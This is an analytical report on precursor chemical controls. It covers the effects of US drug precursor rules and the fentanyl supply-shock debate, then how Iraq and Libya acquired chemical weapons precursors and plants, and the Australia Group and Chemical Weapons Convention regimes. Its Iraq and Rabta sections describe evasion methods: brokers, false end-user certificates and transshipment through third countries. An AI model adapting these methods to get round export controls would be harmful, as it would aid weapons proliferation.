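The 1988 US statute covered acetic anhydride, an industrial chemical that heroin producers need, and potassium permanganate, which is used to make cocaine. Its rules took effect in late 1989 and required companies to keep records, file reports and give at least 15 days' notice of a large import or export. Later rules covered more chemicals. The table gives the effects that James K. Cunningham's team estimated, as Giommoni and colleagues report them.

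| Rule | Drug | Price | Purity | Amount seized | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, acetic anhydride | Heroin | +93% | −40% | −27% | 2–5 years |
| 1989, potassium permanganate and solvents | Cocaine | +36% | −4% | −28% | 1–2 years |
| 1992, two common acids | Cocaine | None | None | −29% | Not given |
| 1995, another solvent | Cocaine | +25% | None | None | Not given |
| 2005, mixtures containing acetic anhydride | Heroin | None | None | None | – |
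| 2006, sodium permanganate | Cocaine | +100% | −35% | −22% | None by 2011 |

The 1989 heroin estimates are large but hard to trust. According to Giommoni, the study behind them is one of only two among Cunningham's twelve that had no control series. It therefore can't rule out a change that affected all drugs at once. Such a change did happen, since emergency department mentions of marijuana fell about as much as mentions of heroin by late 1990.

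The mechanism is also doubtful. Heroin sold in the United States came mainly from Mexico and Southeast Asia, so for the American rule to have had this effect, laboratories in both places must have depended on American acetic anhydride and gone years without finding another supplier. Other governments were starting to apply the 1988 UN convention at about the same time, which may have made other suppliers harder to find. In that case, the American rule would explain only part of the effect.

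The 2005 rule probably failed because heroin producers rarely used the mixtures it covered. Cunningham's team suggests the rule may still have stopped them from turning to mixtures later, but a price series can't show that.

### Cocaine after 2006

Cunningham, Callaghan and Liu (2015), in *US federal cocaine essential ('precursor') chemical regulation impacts on US cocaine availability*, tracked cocaine's purity-adjusted price, purity and seizures each month from January 1987 to April 2011. After the 2006 rule on sodium permanganate, the price of pure cocaine doubled and purity fell by 35 per cent, so buyers paid about 30 per cent more for a gram as sold (2 × 0.65 = 1.3).

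Other data confirm that Americans used less cocaine. The number of people who reported using it in the past year fell by 32 per cent and had barely recovered eight years later. The University of Florida's *Federal Law Regulating a Chemical Needed to Make Cocaine Helps Protect Mothers* (2017) describes a study by Chris Delcher's team, which found that cocaine-related hospital stays for new mothers and babies fell "almost immediately" after the rule. But such a quick effect is a problem for the theory, because cocaine takes a long time to get from the coca field to the street.

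The 1989 cocaine result has a more obvious alternative explanation. The rule took effect within two or three months of the start of that year's crackdown on cocaine traffickers, and the crackdown could easily have raised the price by 36 per cent for a year or two without any shortage of permanganate.

It is also odd that the 2006 effect lasted so long. After 1989, suppliers in other countries took over the trade in cocaine chemicals, and the market recovered within two years. American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute for potassium permanganate, then surged in the early 2000s. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that this surge may explain why the 2006 rule had such a strong effect, since the rule covered sodium permanganate and cocaine producers may well have been using it. But the surge doesn't explain why nobody replaced the American sodium permanganate in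 eight years, when foreign suppliers had replaced American potassium permanganate in two. Wider international controls by 2006 may be part of the answer, or something else may have kept supply down.

*Uncle Sam's Cocaine Nosedive*, a paper on the many possible causes of the fall, found no consensus and raised the possibility of a "perfect storm" of several factors. Colombia was pulling up more coca by hand and intercepting more cocaine, Mexico was unstable, and sodium permanganate was harder to get. On this view, the rule contributed to the fall but was not the main reason for it.

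### Caulkins's black box

Jonathan Caulkins called the cocaine study the most significant drug policy paper of the century, unless it was wrong. His *Commentary on Cunningham et al. (2015)* (2015) is subtitled "Essential chemical controls-miracle from a black box?", where the black box is everything between the rule and the street price. American distributors had to register with the DEA and keep records, and soon afterwards cocaine became weaker and more expensive in American cities. The time series doesn't show whether laboratories in Colombia ran short of permanganate, how long their stocks lasted, or what their chemists tried instead.

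Caulkins supported the work and proposed that other researchers check it by repeating the analysis, looking for the same shock in other countries' data, or collecting different kinds of evidence, such as qualitative accounts.

Comparing the United States with other countries is useful because European users buy cocaine from the same Andean producers. If laboratories made less, Europe should have had a shortage too. A shortage only in the United States would more likely have come from American demand or trouble on the route through Mexico. Traffickers could make this comparison less reliable by sending scarce cocaine wherever it earned most.

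Colombia's campaign against laboratories and shipments would also have reduced supply everywhere, so even a clear shortage in Europe would not prove that permanganate controls were the cause. Countries that buy mainly Peruvian or Bolivian cocaine would be a better test, because producers in Peru and Bolivia also need an oxidising agent but were not directly affected by the Colombian campaign.

### China's 2019 ban

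Before 2019, Chinese sellers mailed finished fentanyl to buyers in North America. *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* reports that Chinese fentanyl made up 40 per cent of the fentanyl seized from international mail in 2018, most of it over 90 per cent pure. China had listed fentanyl and eleven of its chemical relatives in 1996, but manufacturers could still make unlisted ones. In May 2019 China banned the whole family.

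The ban reduced China's direct exports of fentanyl, but Chinese firms could still sell the chemicals for making it. Mexican organisations bought them and became the main suppliers of American fentanyl. This was displacement in both place and product, since production moved to Mexico and China exported precursors instead of the drug.

Canada's experience was similar. According to *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care*, criminal groups in British Columbia converted methamphetamine laboratories to fentanyl when imports fell, and fentanyl became much easier to get. Police estimated that one laboratory they raided in May 2021 could have made 26 kilograms of pure fentanyl a week. Canadian border officers had seized about 7.4 kilograms in the previous year. Comparing these figures exaggerates the change, because the first is potential output and the second includes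 only the imports that officers caught. Still, if availability did rise overall, the displacement share in Canada was above 1.

In Brookings' *The Killing Drugs* (2024), Caulkins gave a reason to expect this to keep happening. He said that a lost coca or poppy crop takes a growing season to replace, while a synthetic drug laboratory can replace a seized batch in a day or two. The laboratory depends only on precursors, which he said are also "pretty easy to make."

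### The case for a fentanyl supply shock

By then, however, American fentanyl deaths were already falling. They had risen more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026, *Science*) argues that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade was largely responsible. Its co-authors include Caulkins and Peter Reuter, who had both long been cautious about claims for precursor control.

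They cite DEA figures in which the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Seizures fell by 37 per cent from their peak. Reddit posts complaining of a fentanyl shortage increased in July 2023, spiked later that year and stayed common in 2024. Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* adds that, according to the DEA, producers in Mexico were finding it harder to get key ingredients from China.

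Seizures and Reddit posts are weak evidence by themselves. One American official said seizures fell because the government had moved thousands of agents from drug cases to immigration arrests, but the Trump administration moved them in 2025, too late to explain a fall by the end of 2024.

The evidence from Canada is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it is close to the test Caulkins had proposed for cocaine. Canadian producers make most of the country's fentanyl, so enforcement at the Mexican border should hardly affect them. Yet deaths fell in Canada at about the same time as in the United States. The two countries had different drug policies, but the producers supplying each relied on Chinese precursors.

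The claim that China caused the shortage is separate and weaker. The United States had been pressing China for years to act against precursor sellers, but their formal agreement dates from November 2023, several months after American deaths began to fall. Earlier Chinese enforcement could have started the decline, but Vangelov and colleagues say only that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Nobody has shown which suppliers closed or how much they had been selling.

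### Purity and deaths by region

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the theory by comparing national purity figures with death rates in each region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should both rise and fall with it.

| Change in monthly fentanyl death rate | July 2022 to September 2023 (purity up from 12.8% to 25.8%) | October 2023 to September 2024 (purity down from 24.7% to 11.2%) |
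|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Deaths rose only in the West while purity doubled. Something other than purity must have been reducing deaths elsewhere, unless the purity figures are wrong.

They may well be wrong. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA directed its laboratories towards seizures of 800 grams or more, which tend to be purer than what users buy, and it warned against reading the figures as a trend. Its laboratories put average purity in 2023 at 19.7 per cent in one set of samples and 33.5 per cent in another. This undermines both the purity evidence for a supply shock and the test. If wholesale samples created much of the apparent rise in purity, there was little reason to expect deaths to follow.

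Dasgupta and colleagues also show that a simple correlation proves little here. Vangelov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. But deaths also correlated with inflation (0.63) and consumer confidence (−0.73), neither of which can directly cause a fatal overdose. All of these series moved sharply during and after the pandemic, so they would correlate whether or not one caused another.

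A better method is to remove the trend and test whether unexpected changes in purity coincide with unexpected changes in deaths in the same month. Using national data from July 2022 to September 2024, Dasgupta and colleagues found that a one-point change in purity went with a change of 0.026 deaths per 100,000 people. The 13.5-point fall in purity after October 2023 would then account for about 0.35 fewer deaths per 100,000 a month. The actual falls in deaths ranged from 0.72 in the South and West to 1.02 in the Northeast, so purity would explain between a third and a half of the decline. This estimate is rough because the model fits the data poorly, and errors in the purity figures would make the effect look smaller than it is.

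Evidence that doesn't depend on DEA seizures suggests that fentanyl exposure really fell. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) studied 339 people who entered a Chicago methadone programme between 2023 and 2025. Among those who tested positive, fentanyl concentrations were about 54 per cent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 per cent lower in 2025. Concentrations of morphine, which the body produces from heroin, did not change, so there was no sign that patients had returned to heroin. The study covered only one clinic, and its patients were mostly men in their fifties.

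### Explanations that don't need a shortage

Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025), in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*, attribute much of the decline to two slower changes. Fewer people were using opioids, partly because doctors were prescribing them less and partly because many users had died. Fentanyl had also "saturated" the market by replacing nearly all the heroin, so few users were left to make the dangerous switch from heroin to fentanyl.

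They estimate deaths with a simple formula:

deaths = people at risk × overdoses per person × chance that an overdose is fatal

Under the formula, opioid deaths between 2016 and 2023 would have been about 110,000 higher if the number of people at risk had stayed at its 2016 level, and 260,000 lower if fentanyl's part in overdoses had not grown. So the fall in the number of people at risk was already preventing many deaths while total deaths were still rising.

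But these estimates stop in 2023, just as the sharp fall began. Saturation explains why deaths would stop rising, because each dose stays as dangerous as before. A slow decline in the number of users could then reduce deaths gradually, but it is hard to see how it could cut them by a third in 18 months. Saturation happened first in the East, where fentanyl arrived first, which fits the early falls in the Northeast and Midwest. But after October 2023 deaths fell by 44 to 49 per cent in every region, which suggests a cause that affected the whole country at once.

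The end of the pandemic is one such cause. In a paper described by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue that overdoses rose above their long-run trend during the pandemic and then returned to it. The surge may also have killed many of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk. This probably explains part of the fall but is unlikely to explain all of it. Opioid deaths in 2025 were running at about half their 2022 level, and a return to a rising trend could produce that drop only if more than half of the 2022 deaths came from the pandemic surge.

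Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, became easier to get in these years. More users smoked fentanyl instead of injecting it, and dealers mixed in sedatives such as xylazine, which makes people sleep and so use less often. These changes probably helped, but most were gradual.

Changes inside the Mexican trade could also have reduced supply without any shortage of chemicals. Giangrande and Swartz cite reports that the organisations controlling production restricted output to avoid police attention and support prices. A war within the Sinaloa cartel cut some routes to the border, though it began more than a year after deaths began to fall. Neither easily explains the fall in Canada.

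The Canadian data are still consistent with causes other than a shortage. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, while purity stayed high until early 2024. Deaths then dropped more sharply as purity fell. The American pattern looks similar. Slower changes probably started the decline in deaths in many places, and a shortage most likely made it much steeper from late 2023.

### Steady prices and missing suppliers

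The street price of fentanyl didn't rise, but that is weak evidence against a shortage. Inter-American Dialogue reports one explanation, that demand shrank along with supply. Another is that dealers kept the price of a bag the same and put less fentanyl in it. If purity did fall from 25 to 11 per cent, the price of pure fentanyl more than doubled while the price of a bag stayed the same.

Dilution also answers part of the criticism in Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, which correctly points out that lower purity does not mean fewer bags are on sale. A market selling the same number of weaker bags is still selling less fentanyl, and the risk of a fatal overdose depends on how much fentanyl is in a dose.

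Caulkins called it a puzzle that traffickers have not found another source. The Cato Institute says India and Myanmar also supply precursors, and it expects sellers there to gain from a Chinese crackdown. Driscoll (2026) reports in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* that producers also still had access to other chemicals and methods. Yet fentanyl levels in Chicago patients fell again in 2025, so any new suppliers had not restored the old supply there.

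A smaller market may have made a new supply chain less worthwhile to build, and Caulkins thinks later enforcement in the United States, Mexico and Canada helped the shortage last. Or the shortage may not have been caused mainly by a lack of precursors, in which case there is no puzzle. Customs records or price quotes from chemical sellers in China and India would help settle this.

### Replacement opioids

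A shortage of one opioid can lead to the use of another. After the Taliban banned opium growing in 2000, heroin eventually returned to Norway, but Estonia's market switched to fentanyl, which is far more potent. By contrast, Reuter told Filter that Australia's heroin shortage of 2000 brought substantial benefits, though methamphetamine use rose for a time.

In the United States, the most likely replacements for fentanyl are nitazenes, a family of strong opioids made from different chemicals, and carfentanil, a much stronger relative. The Cato Institute reports that nitazenes are turning up more often in toxicology tests, and Dowell and colleagues warn that carfentanil could increase deaths again. Dealers also add medetomidine, a sedative that makes overdoses harder to treat.

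So far, deaths from these drugs have not offset the decline in fentanyl deaths. Giangrande and Swartz report 81,250 opioid overdose deaths in the United States in 2022, 79,002 in 2023 and 53,772 in 2024. Early, incomplete figures for 2025 show 39,931. These totals cover all opioids, so they include deaths that investigators traced to nitazenes or carfentanil. Coroners may miss some deaths from drugs they don't test for, but they would have to miss tens of thousands a year to cancel out the decline.

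## How did Western firms supply the Iraqi and Libyan chemical weapons programmes?

Unlike drug producers, who have to hide their purchases from their governments, Iraq and Libya were states with oil revenue, their own banks, and ministries that could sign for any purchase. In the 1980s Western companies sold Iraq most of what it needed to make mustard gas and nerve agents, often legally. When exporting countries began to restrict the trade in 1984, Iraq turned to brokers for the chemicals and started building plants to make them itself. The brokers delivered within about a year, and Iraq's output of chemical weapons kept rising. The plants had contributed little by the time the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

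### The pesticide cover

Iraq launched its large-scale chemical weapons programme in June 1981, nine months into its war with Iran. It could not make the equipment or the precursors itself, so it needed a cover story for foreign sellers. According to the *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN's weapons inspectors, Iraq chose pesticides because making them took much the same technology, equipment and raw materials as making chemical weapons, and because its farms needed them. The official buyer was the State Establishment for Pesticide Production (SEPP), a front for a military project in the desert near Samarra, north-west of Baghdad.

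According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), Iraqi agencies at first dealt directly with suppliers, paid through state banks and usually left the shipping to the seller. No international controls covered dual-use chemical goods at the time. The inspectors established that more than 200 foreign suppliers, only some of whom knew what their goods were for, had contributed to Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990.

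The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, published a similar figure in October 1990, listing 207 firms in 22 countries, 86 of them West German, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. That list included nuclear suppliers and came mostly from open sources. The inspectors' count is more reliable because they had contracts, bank records and the markings on crates, although they withheld the suppliers' names. Neither total shows how many firms supplied the chemical programme alone.

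### The plants at Samarra

West German businesses, working from East German designs, supervised construction in Iraq of what was then the world's most modern chemical weapons complex, according to CIA (2004), the report of the American weapons search led by Charles Duelfer. The best-known contractors were Karl Kolb, a laboratory equipment company near Frankfurt, and its affiliate Pilot Plant. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra*, which traced many of the suppliers in 1988, found that the two had overlapping owners and managers. They sold Iraq four "pilot plants", which are bigger than a laboratory but smaller than a full factory.

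Helmut Maier, who managed both companies, denied that Samarra made weapons and stressed that the plants were modest. A consultant to the US government calculated from Karl Kolb's own figures that they could make at least 600 tonnes of nerve agent a year. Iraq later declared 394 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin for 1988, its peak year, so the plants were big enough to supply a war.

West German officials had no power to stop the original sales, because the country did not require licences for such equipment until 1984. But it was possible to guess the purpose. MERIP, a magazine on Middle Eastern politics, reports that in January 1982 a Frankfurt consultant, Joachim Schulz, refused to sell expertise to Iraq on Karl Kolb's behalf, saying he had no doubt that the goal was nerve gas.

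By 1983, the British government had American intelligence suggesting that Iraq was making mustard gas at Samarra with British equipment, according to a Foreign Office file described in The Independent's *Why Britain backed down on banning Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons*. An Indian contractor had bought pumps from a British company, Weir Pumps, without saying what they were for. British officials wanted to slow Iraq down but advised against Britain acting alone. They thought a ban on sales to Iraq would look discriminatory, because international law prohibited using chemical weapons first but not owning them. They also feared that a ban would draw attention to Britain's own exports of CS gas, a riot-control agent.

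West Germany's 1984 rule required a licence to export plants, parts and equipment that a buyer could divert to chemical weapons. Pilot Plant's owners challenged it, and a court in Kassel ruled in the company's favour. The government appealed, which left the rule in doubt for years. Maier complained that the rule would forbid him to export a coffee cup, since somebody could mix chemicals in one. He had a point about the wording, because nearly all chemical equipment is dual-use, but governments should respond by checking the buyer rather than leaving the trade unregulated. His engineers kept servicing the Samarra plants until late 1987.

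### Chemicals before the curbs

In 1983 the Belgian factory of an American company, Phillips Petroleum, sold Iraq 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in ink and textile printing that is also a precursor of mustard gas. Belgium required no licence for the sale. A Dutch trading firm, KBS, negotiated it and arranged the transport. When Iraq asked for another 500 tonnes in 1984, Phillips refused because reports of gas attacks had begun to reach the West. Dutch officials also warned KBS that year, and the firm helped them stop further shipments.

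In March 1984, American customs officers at New York's Kennedy airport found 74 drums of a nerve agent ingredient labelled for the "Ministry of Pesticides" in Baghdad. No rule barred the export, but the officers held the drums until the government banned exports of that chemical and four others to Iran and Iraq.

Such seizures were rare. Often, as the Monitor found, the details of a sale came out only afterwards, if at all.

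### Brokers and false destinations

In 1984 a UN mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Several governments then began licensing exports of some precursors, and from 1985 they coordinated their rules through what became the Australia Group. Iraq responded by moving its orders to countries that had no controls or did not fully apply them, and it bought more of some goods than it needed in case the rules tightened further. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* adds that Iraq tried to buy foreign companies to get their technology.

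Iraq also bought through more intermediaries. Its state oil-refining organisation signed contracts for the chemical programme. Brokers used their offices in third countries to obtain end-user certificates, which state who will receive the goods. Other firms then bought from the manufacturer and shipped the goods by a roundabout route to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi haulier collected them. Each extra intermediary raised the price, but Iraq still bought more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical on a false certificate.

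Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, was the most important publicly named trader. According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he bought more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan between 1984 and 1988 and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. After 1984 he was Iraq's only supplier of the chemical.

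Some of it came from Alcolac, a company in Baltimore. JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reports that Nu Kraft, a Brooklyn company that van Anraat represented in Europe, bought about 500 tonnes from Alcolac between November 1987 and March 1988. By then American law required a licence for such chemicals and banned their export to Iraq. According to the documents, the customers were in western Europe. The cargo went to Antwerp and Rotterdam, and three of the four shipments continued to Jordan. American officials believed that Iraq was the real destination.

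Alcolac's chemicals also went to Iran, Iraq's opponent in the war. An Iranian diplomat in Bonn arranged three shipments. Customs officers intercepted the last one and replaced the chemicals with water so that they could trace its route. Investigators had picked out Alcolac because its records were vague about where its chemicals were going. A licensing office might have stopped the sales if it had asked about the destination beforehand.

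The Dutch court findings allow a rough estimate of the displacement share for thiodiglycol. Van Anraat supplied at least 1,116 tonnes, which the appeal court put at no less than 38 per cent of everything Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. Other suppliers therefore sold Iraq at most about 1,800 tonnes before they stopped in 1984, or 450 tonnes a year over four years. Van Anraat delivered about 400 tonnes a year between the summer of 1985 and the spring of 1988, which gives a displacement share of nearly nine tenths. If the gap of up to a year before his first delivery is included, the share falls to about two thirds. The true share could be lower, since Iraq probably did most of its early buying in 1983 and 1984.

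Despite the gap, Iraq made about 350 tonnes of mustard gas in 1985, more than twice as much as in 1983, presumably with the help of stockpiled chemicals.

### Selling without a licence

Some sellers ignored the new rules. Water Engineering Trading (WET), a small Hamburg firm, sold SEPP more than $11 million worth of machinery between 1984 and 1987, along with tonnes of chemicals that included a nerve agent precursor. Its lawyer told the Monitor that the managers knew they needed permission but shipped anyway out of commercial expediency, because an application could take 12 months. He had an interest in making the offence sound like impatience, but a year's wait does give even honest exporters a reason to break the rules, and dishonest ones can use it as an excuse.

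MERIP, citing the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that WET's manager, Peter Leifer, had worked for West Germany's foreign intelligence service since 1986. It also reports that at least two other businessmen later arrested over exports to Iraq had been on the agency's payroll. If this is true, part of the West German government could have known about the trade while other officials were trying to restrict it. The reports don't establish what Leifer told the agency, or whether anyone there could have stopped the sales without exposing a source.

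### The chlorine plant at Falluja

Brokers could get round the controls on precursors, but Iraq still depended on foreign suppliers who might stop selling. SEPP's longer-term plan was to make everything it needed in Iraq (Leigh, 2003, *How deal got the green light despite nerve gas warning*). In December 1984 it ordered a chlorine plant for Falluja, west of Baghdad, from Uhde Ltd, the British subsidiary of a German engineering company.

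SEPP said the chlorine was for treating water. The CIA believed that Iraq already had three chlorine plants, which made more than enough for that purpose. Chlorine is a basic industrial chemical, but Britain's Ministry of Defence pointed out that Iraq could also use it to make precursors for both mustard gas and nerve agents. A Foreign Office official warned ministers of a "strong possibility" that the new plant would help to make mustard gas.

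The contract also looked odd because Uhde Ltd had only a handful of employees. The Foreign Office wondered whether the company's German parent was using it to avoid the German authorities, who had recently blocked similar orders. When Britain asked about this, Bonn replied that the deal had a British part because Germany's export credit agency would not insure such a large contract. Richard Luce, a Foreign Office minister, complained that the West Germans seemed to have avoided giving any formal view of what the plant was for.

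British ministers could have stopped this sale without a new export law by refusing to insure it, because Uhde had said that banks would not lend it working capital unless the government's export credit agency insured the contract. Ministers approved the insurance as part of a wider policy of cultivating Saddam Hussein. After the 1991 war left some of Iraq's bills unpaid, the agency paid Uhde about £300,000. Of all these sales, this is the clearest case of political preference, because officials had been warned and had the power to act.

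Uhde's parent company maintains that the plant was a normal one that could make only chlorine and caustic soda. That may be true of the plant as delivered, but Iraq was suspected of planning to add its own equipment later.

The United States also put its relations with Iraq first. Its diplomats condemned the use of poison gas, but the State Department repeatedly opposed economic sanctions. In 1988, after Iraq gassed its own Kurdish citizens, Congress nearly imposed sanctions.

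### How far did Iraq get by 1991?

Iraq planned three precursor plants near Falluja in 1985 and began building them between 1986 and 1988. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Chemical Weapons Program Profile* reports that Iraq was operating precursor plants there before 1991. But the inspectors concluded that Iraq had imported about 95 per cent of the precursors it used to make chemical weapons.

Iraq's own declarations also suggest that it imported most of its precursors. In 1994 it declared 17,657 tonnes of traceable imported precursors, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. The Wisconsin Project puts Iraq's declared total, including what it made itself, at 20,150 tonnes. If the two figures are comparable, the remaining 12 per cent includes everything Iraq made itself and probably some imports that nobody could trace.

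SEPP did not accept the Falluja chlorine plant until May 1990, too late for the war with Iran, which ended in August 1988. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq started several more precursor projects after 1988, and that the 1991 war interrupted them.

Iraq might have become self-sufficient in precursors with a few more years. In a paper summarised by The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, the CIA forecast that Iraq would make nearly all its own precursors by 1993. The forecast may have overestimated Iraq's progress, because the same paper put Iraq's output at the end of the Iran–Iraq war at 2,000 tonnes of chemical agent a year, while the figures Iraq later declared come to about 1,100 tonnes for 1987, its peak year. Even if the forecast was right, Iraq would have needed nine years from the first export curbs to replace foreign precursors.

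Nearly all of Iraq's production equipment also came from abroad. Most governments that restricted the chemicals did not yet restrict the machinery for making them, and one diplomat told the Monitor that equipment was "the soft spot" in the controls. Effective equipment controls would have done much more in 1981 than in 1988, when the Samarra plant was already running.

Iraq acknowledged to the inspectors that the curbs led to shortages of precursors and equipment in the late 1980s, and UNMOVIC concludes that export licensing significantly slowed its procurement. But the figures in the CIA's *Al Muthanna Chemical Weapons Complex* show little sign that output fell during the war with Iran. Mustard gas production rose from 350 tonnes in 1985 to almost 900 in 1987. Sarin production rose from 5 tonnes in 1984 to 209 in 1987, then nearly doubled in 1988. Mustard gas production fell to close to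 500 tonnes in 1988, but Iraq stopped production when the war ended in August, so the monthly rate had hardly dropped.

Iraq used almost two thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of its war with Iran, well after the export controls began. It might have made and used even more without the controls, but nobody can say how much more because its demand was growing so fast. The controls did not protect Iranian soldiers or the Kurds of Halabja, where a gas attack killed thousands of people in March 1988.

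### Rabta

Libya bought most of a chemical weapons factory using export papers that gave a false destination. It built the factory at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, in the second half of the 1980s and called it a pharmaceutical plant. The main supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, West Germany. West Germany's 1984 licensing rule was already in force, so Imhausen's papers described a pharmaceutical project for a company in Hong Kong. Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi-born businessman, organised much of the work through his own firms. Engineers at Salzgitter, a state-owned German group, drew up plans for the factory, which they said they thought would be built in Hong Kong.

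The United States raised Rabta with the West German government in 1988. Bonn at first said it had no proof of German involvement, and changed its position only after the American press took up the story. In February 1989 it gave parliament a report that detailed what German companies had done and showed that German agencies had been receiving hints for years. Bonn was cautious partly because the West German constitution gave companies a broad right to export, which the government could limit only in certain circumstances, whereas American officials could block a sale by citing national security.

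The scandal led US customs officers to look harder at chemical exports. As a result, they examined Alcolac's records about a year after the company's last known shipment to Nu Kraft.

### Prosecutions

At the end of 1988, the Monitor could find only one Western company that a court had punished for illegal chemical exports, the Dutch trader Melchemie. Melchemie had sold Iraq several chemicals, including a nerve agent precursor whose export the Netherlands prohibited. The table gives the outcomes of the main cases.

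| Defendant | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Melchemie (Netherlands) | Illegal exports to Iraq | Fine of 100,000 guilders ($50,000), 1986 |
| Alcolac (United States) | Knowingly breaking export law | Guilty plea to one count, 1989 |
| Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, head of Imhausen-Chemie | Illegal exports to Libya and tax evasion | Five years in prison, 1990 |
| Frans van Anraat | Complicity in war crimes | 15 years in 2005, raised to 17 in 2007 |

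West German investigators seized a truckload of documents from Karl Kolb and Pilot Plant, but by the end of 1988 they had still not said whether they would bring charges. WET's lawyer expected his clients to face trial for export offences. He said the maximum sentence was three years but thought a fine more likely. The tax charge against Hippenstiel-Imhausen probably helps to explain his five-year sentence.

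Italian police arrested van Anraat in 1989 at the request of the United States, which wanted to try him for illegal exports. He went to live in Iraq instead and was not tried until 2005, after the American invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government. Dutch judges convicted him over the gas attacks in Iran and Iraq but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove that he shared the intent. According to the International Crimes Database, the Supreme Court took six months off his sentence in 2009 because the case had lasted so long.

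The appeal court said it wanted the sentence to warn other traders. A prison term of more than 16 years is a serious warning, but it came some 20 years after the first shipments, and prosecutors had to prove a link to war crimes to get it. In the 1980s, a trader considering an order from SEPP could judge the risk of punishment only by Melchemie's $50,000 fine. WET's sales of machinery alone were worth more than 200 times that amount.

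## Did export licensing and treaty lists stop later chemical weapons programmes?

Iraq's was the only one of five later chemical weapons efforts that clearly stopped, and it did so while the country was under UN inspection and an embargo on nearly all its trade. Syria built a large arsenal despite export licensing, and kept part of it after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, bought its chemicals legally at home, and the Islamic State made mustard gas on territory it had captured. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018 was not on the convention's lists.

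### The Australia Group

The export curbs of 1984 differed from country to country. According to the Australia Group's *History*, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, at Australia's suggestion, to align their rules. The group now has 42 countries plus the European Union. It has no treaty and no inspectors, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

The Australia Group decides by consensus what its members should control. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes five shared lists, covering chemical weapons precursors, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal diseases and toxins, and plant diseases. Many countries outside the group base their controls on these lists, partly because a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to have export controls.

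Some of the rules look like a response to Iraq and Rabta. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) tell officials to consider the role of brokers in a sale, whether the end-user certificate is authentic, and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. They also cover whole plants designed to make weapon agents or controlled precursors. A "catch-all" rule requires a licence for unlisted goods if the government tells the exporter that the goods may be meant for chemical or biological weapons. Exporters who know that goods are meant for such weapons must report it.

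Members notify each other when they refuse a licence. If one country has refused an order, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale to the same buyer. This "no undercut" rule is meant to prevent displacement between suppliers, but it has two large limits. The second country may still approve the sale after consulting, and the rule does not apply to refusals under the catch-all.

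The refusals are confidential, so nobody outside the group can count them, check whether the buyers went elsewhere or estimate a displacement share.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention came into force in April 1997. It bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, and its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check compliance. Under its definition, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. The three schedules determine which chemicals members must declare and which plants inspectors visit.

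| | Contents | What members must declare | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapon agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and their closest precursors | Production facilities, within a national limit of one tonne for research, medicine and protection | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with limited lawful uses, such as thiodiglycol | Plants that make, process or use more than a set amount, usually one tonne a year | Banned since April 2000 |
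| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Nearly every country has joined the convention, so its limits on trade with non-members now affect only a handful, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants. A member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

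Police may use riot-control agents such as CS gas, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), the director-general said that members need not accept regular inspections of their stocks of these agents, so inspectors cannot verify that only the police use them. In each of three investigations, two laboratories found CS in grenade and soil samples that Ukraine had collected along the front line.

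### Iraq after 1991

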